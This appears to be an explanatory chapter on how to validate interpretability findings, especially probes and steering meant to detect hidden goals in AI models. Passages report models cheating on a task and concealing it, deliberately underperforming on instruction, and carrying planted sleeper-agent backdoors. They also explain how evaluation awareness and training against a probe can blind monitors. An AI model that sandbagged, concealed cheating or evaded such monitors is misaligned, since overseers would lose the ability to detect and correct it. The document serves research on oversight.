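A probe is itself a trained model, and a large enough one can learn a task that the network never learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and were trained on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types.

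For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "cat" drew tag 17, it kept tag 17 in every sentence. ELMo had no reason to learn these tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
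|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it learned the random tags almost as well. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

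Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes the word easier to recognise.

When selectivity is low, researchers can't tell what the probe has exploited, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, so the property may still be present. The measure can also underrate a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on random tags and was the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a network can't encode a random task. Activations usually identify the word, and in the control task the word determines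 the tag.

A useful control therefore has to preserve the shortcut that a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting an activation's position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept this shortcut available. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone probing the maze agent for its target could similarly give each maze a random label, to see how much of the probe's accuracy comes from recognising mazes.

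### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for matches that would occur by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and some causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Searching many places makes a false hit more likely. If a researcher tests 80 layers, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false hit, the chance of at least one is 55%.

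Correcting for the number of tests removes the easy cases. The harder ones are those in which a probe beats chance by a wide margin because even an untrained network passes along much of its input. The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with fresh random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For large models, the paper suggests comparisons that need less compute, such as shuffling the labels or randomising a single block of the network.

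This test changed the conclusions of all three of the paper's experiments. In BERT, another early language model, linear probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers.

In the third experiment, researchers searched for a world model in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that the places' names produced. The vectors for the names already gave an R² of about 0.45 before they reached the first layer. When the researchers kept these vectors but randomised all the layers, the R² at the last layer was still about 0.38. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the end of the network the difference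 was far too large to be chance. Pythia's layers do seem to improve the representation of location they receive, but anyone who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the layers with all of it.

Othello-GPT easily passed the same kind of test, which compares how well a probe works on a trained network and on an untrained one. A probe for a goal stated in the prompt might fail, because even an untrained network's activations will differ between "fetch the gem" and "fetch the cheese". Failure would rule out the claim that the probe found something the network learned in training, but the network could still be using the goal information it passes on from the prompt.

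### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Causal tests are supposed to make up for the weaknesses of probes. In one rigorous version, called causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network's activations. For the maze agent, the algorithm might store a target and then compare each move with it. The researcher replaces the stored target in the algorithm with the one from another run, makes the matching swap inside the network, and checks whether both give the same output. The share of swaps that produce matching outputs is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

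Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that even a perfect score can be meaningless. The matching depends on a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, so that the researcher can edit one coordinate and convert the result back. If this function can take any form, then some choice of it will fit any algorithm for a task to any network, given five assumptions:

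- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the function can act as an enormous lookup table. Because every input produces distinct activations, the function can identify the input from them and map it to activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The function then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

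The last assumption mattered little in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Their algorithm tracked the order of the names. With a flexible matching function, it agreed with language models on 100% of swaps, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. With a linear function, agreement was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model, and during training it broadly followed the model's performance on the task.

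The theorem no longer applies if the function is restricted to linear maps, but the search may then miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. The restriction also doesn't fully prevent false findings. Linear functions sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the network got the answer right, so they may have learned part of the task too.

Testing on new cases is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible function on names it had not seen in training, agreement was low, as it would be for a lookup table, which has no entry for a new name. Similarly, a researcher who fitted a "target" variable on mazes with cheese and gems could test it on mazes with a star, and could also run the same procedure on an untrained agent.

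### Patches that open a new route

A linear edit can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network that has three hidden activations. It receives a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output is always x, and h₃ carries it. Nothing reads h₁, while h₂ would affect the output but is always 0.

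Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂. The patch shifts the activations (1, 0, 1) along this direction until h₁ + h₂ equals 5, its value in the other run, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The researcher might conclude that the direction represents the input, although it leaves out h₃. The patch changes the output because it turns part of the difference in h₁, which the network ignores, into a change in h₂, which affects the output but which the network never activates on its own.

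Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming who received the drink. They optimised a direction in one MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately) until patching along it shifted the model's answer. Earlier circuit analysis had found that this layer contributed little to the task. They did the same in the residual stream. The figures show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with anything above 100% meaning that the preference reversed on average:

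| Where | Replacing everything there | Patching one direction | The same, without the part later layers can't read |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The last column shows how well each direction works after removing the part that nothing reads. A direction that the network really uses should work nearly as well without that part, but only the one in the residual stream did.

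Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check can reject a faithful direction. When they apply it to h₃ in the toy network, removing the unread part of h₃ lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. But the output drops only because the trimmed direction is shorter. Patching normally uses directions of length 1, and rescaling the trimmed direction to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after trimming and rescaling, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the toy network's distinctions artificial, because rotating its coordinates swaps the roles of the directions.

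Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They mention scores of around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial shifts still matter, because several components often contribute to one signal and three such shifts together would change the answer.

Replacing the entire MLP layer did not move the model towards the wrong name (the effect was −8%), but replacing one direction inside it moved the model almost halfway there. The patch must therefore do something that a normal run does not, unless the layer contains two signals that usually cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues think is unlikely. The result is still a fact about the network's structure, as Wu and colleagues would say, but a claim about a model's goal concerns what drives its choices when nobody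 is editing it.

Patching can also find one real route and miss another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. Each fully explains the output when the other is disabled, so a researcher who tested only one would mistake half of the explanation for all of it. Forcing A on while the input is off, then doing the same with B, shows that each can turn on the output. If A and B were copies of a bad goal, an overseer who removed only one would not change the network's output.

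### Decoding without control, and control without decoding

In 2026, several studies found signals that researchers could read but not use for control. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that write computer code by repeatedly revising a partly blank program. The researchers computed a contrast direction between programs that passed their tests and programs that failed. They compared only attempts at the same problem, so that the direction could not simply track problem difficulty. At each model's best layer, a passing program scored higher than a failing one between 67% and 81% of the time. In DiffuCoder, the direction still worked to some extent when the programs differed only by a tiny edit, such as "<" changed to "<=".

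They then steered DiffuCoder with the direction:

| Steering | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions | 42.9% |
| Towards passing | 38.8% |
| Towards failing | 29.8% |

Pushing the direction towards "passing" changes the code but makes it worse. Miglani and colleagues suggest that this is because a general verdict doesn't specify a repair, since one failing program needs a different loop condition and another needs a missing line. They cite two other studies from 2026, on hallucinations and clinical triage, that report a similar gap. A signal that a plan serves the model's goal might also be a general verdict, produced after some other process has chosen the plan.

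Steering can also work when the answer is not readable from the model's intermediate layers. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built steering directions by contrasting prompts that included worked examples of a task with prompts that didn't. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or past tense, on six models, and counted a direction as successful if steering with it gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. To check whether the answer was readable, Nadaf applied each model's output stage to its intermediate layers in runs without steering. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the answer was not readable at any layer. In only 3, the answer was readable but steering failed.

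Part of this gap came from the decoder. A probe with a hidden layer found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. Nadaf checked the probe with control tasks and rejected six apparent successes at naming an object's colour, because the probe had relied on how common each colour was. The other five cases are less surprising given that steering worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. A direction can change which task the model does without containing the answer. The result still counts against the common inference that if steering works at some point in the network, the answer can be read there.

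Steering is known to be unreliable, and its results should also be compared with those of unrelated edits. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to restore the lost accuracy by steering with features from a sparse autoencoder. The best feature recovered 25% of the loss, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. If they had tried only features related to deception, a similar result would have looked like evidence that the features were labeled correctly. Steering with directions from their probes for test awareness recovered less than 5%, while adding a note to the prompt about being in real use recovered 83%.

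### When the goal and the prompt coincide

Even a reading that is decodable, steerable and specific can have the wrong label if two things always occurred together in the data. Suppose the maze agent has one activation that is 3 when the instruction mentions the gem, and another that is 1 when the gem is the agent's target. The researcher computes a contrast direction from the instructions "fetch the gem" and "fetch the cheese". The direction is (3, 1), and the dividing line is a score of 5.

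| Instruction | Activations | Score | Reading | Actual target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the gem | (3, 1) | 10 | Gem | Gem |
| Fetch the cheese | (0, 0) | 0 | Cheese | Cheese |
| Leave the gem and fetch the cheese | (3, 0) | 9 | Gem | Cheese |
| Fetch the red thing | (0, 1) | 1 | Cheese | Gem |

The reading is right in every run like those that produced it, but it fails in both runs where the target and the mention differ. Steering doesn't expose the error, because adding (3, 1) during a cheese run also raises the activation for the target. The agent then walks to the gem, which seems to confirm the label.

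Using all four instructions from the start fixes this. The average is then (1.5, 1) when the gem is the target and (1.5, 0) when the cheese is. The difference is (0, 1), so the mention cancels out. This works only for confusions that somebody has thought of.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small Llama model to judge whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. The model always answered that the statement followed, even when the premise was "Alice is married to Bob" and the statement was "Alice is married to Alice". Yuan and Vlachos computed a direction from the model's successes and failures and used it to steer the model on the contradictions alone. Accuracy on those examples rose from zero to 100%, so steering seemed to have repaired the model's reasoning.

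But success on these questions had almost always coincided with giving the answer "contradiction". When Yuan and Vlachos applied the same steering to rules that the model already handled, its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because it now called valid conclusions contradictions. On other reasoning benchmarks, the steering behaved just like a direct boost to the score of that label. Their check is simple to apply elsewhere:

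1. Find related tasks on which the unedited model scores at least 95%.
2. Apply the edit to all of them.
3. Count the new errors, and how many of them give the answer that the edit was meant to encourage.
4. If accuracy falls and most new errors are of that kind, treat the edit as a push towards one answer.

For a corrigibility direction, the related task would be one where the agent should keep working, such as when a stranger asks it to stop.

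Sometimes researchers don't yet know which of two labels is right. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview reported that a direction for "desperation" rose as the model failed at a task and fell when it found a way to cheat. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that such directions may instead track situations, such as running out of options, that people happen to describe in emotional language. Either label would fit the rise and fall. Peiris proposes checking the emotion directions on episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, which Anthropic had analysed with other tools. If the emotion directions stay flat while features for concealment are active, an overseer who monitored only emotions would miss the concealment. Peiris did not have the access needed to run this test.

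### False alarms when hidden goals are rare

Suppose that a detector has passed all these tests. It flags 99% of the models that have a hidden goal and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. If one model in 1,000 has a hidden goal, then among 100,000 models, 100 have one and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless models. The chance that a flagged model has a hidden goal is

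99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

The flag still justifies a closer look, because it has raised the probability from 0.1% to 9%. A second flag, from a detector with the same error rates, would raise it to about 91% if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a behavioural test would be a better second detector.

The calculation is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure. If a detector raised no false alarms on 60 harmless models, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, only 2% of its flags would be correct. Researchers also need a way to know that the 60 models were harmless.

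### From planted goals to natural ones

The 99% in this example would have to come from models with planted goals, because nobody has a collection of models known to have developed hidden goals by themselves. A well-known case is probes for sleeper agents, which are models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that simple probes can detect these backdoors.

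There is good reason to doubt that this success would carry over to goals that were not planted. Training a model to switch its behaviour at a trigger strongly pushes it to represent one sharp distinction, and simple probes are best at finding sharp distinctions. A goal that emerged gradually, from training aimed at something else, might have no trigger and might be mixed up with ordinary abilities. The researcher also knows what a planted backdoor does, and therefore knows which contrast is likely to reveal it.

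Planted goals can at least expose bad methods. A probe that can't find a backdoor known to exist deserves little trust elsewhere. Researchers can also plant goals in many different ways and test how much a method's success depends on how the goal was planted. AuditBench did this and found that tools that use activations helped with some models and hurt with others, so success doesn't carry over reliably even among models with planted behaviours. If the detector missed half of the dangerous models with natural hidden goals, about 5% of its flags would be correct.

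The model's own awareness creates another gap between tests and real use. Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether Llama-3.3-70B was processing a test or a real request. Their chosen probe ranked a test above a real request 82% of the time, compared with 58% for a classifier that used only the length of the prompt. They then applied it to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception:

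| Prompts | Read as a test |
|---|---|
| Insider trading | 100% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 94% |
| Role-playing | 81% |
| AI liar | 37% |

If the label is right, a deception probe that did well on most of these prompts has been shown to work only where the model could detect that it was being tested. The probe might be detecting tests about lying, and so miss a real lie. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine whether deception probes fail in this way. Researchers could find out by comparing a deception probe's accuracy on realistic and artificial versions of the same situation. Nguyen and colleagues' own probe may also respond partly to format, since the prompts it classified as tests tended to be more structured and included some real users' maths questions.

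Training a model against a probe's output can also make the probe unreliable, because training may remove what the probe detects without removing the behaviour it was meant to indicate.

### A checklist for claiming a find

The list below starts with checks on the reading, then covers the intervention, then the claim. Several items follow the recommendations in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

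1. Before searching, write down what would count as a find and which inputs the claim covers. Specify whether the claim is that the goal is decodable, that the network uses it, or that it is the system's actual goal.
2. Compare the reading with cheap alternatives, such as the text of the prompt, its length and the model's stated confidence. In one of Miglani and colleagues' code models, the probability that the model gave its own program predicted success slightly better than the probe did.
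3. Train the same probe on a control task built around its most likely shortcut.
4. Repeat the whole search on untrained copies of the network, and allow for every layer and direction tried.
5. Test the reading on inputs that separate the goal from whatever accompanied it in the original data, including objects and wording that the search never used.
6. Edit the representation and compare the effect with that of random directions and unrelated features. Repeat the edit without any part of the direction that later layers can't read.
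7. Apply the edit where the model already behaves correctly, and count what breaks.
8. Set up situations in which rival goals lead to different actions, and record the predicted action before running the model.
9. Measure how often the whole procedure flags models with no such goal, and combine that rate with an honest guess at how common the goal is.
10. Publish the explanations that survived every test alongside the preferred one, and say whether the method has ever found a goal that nobody planted.
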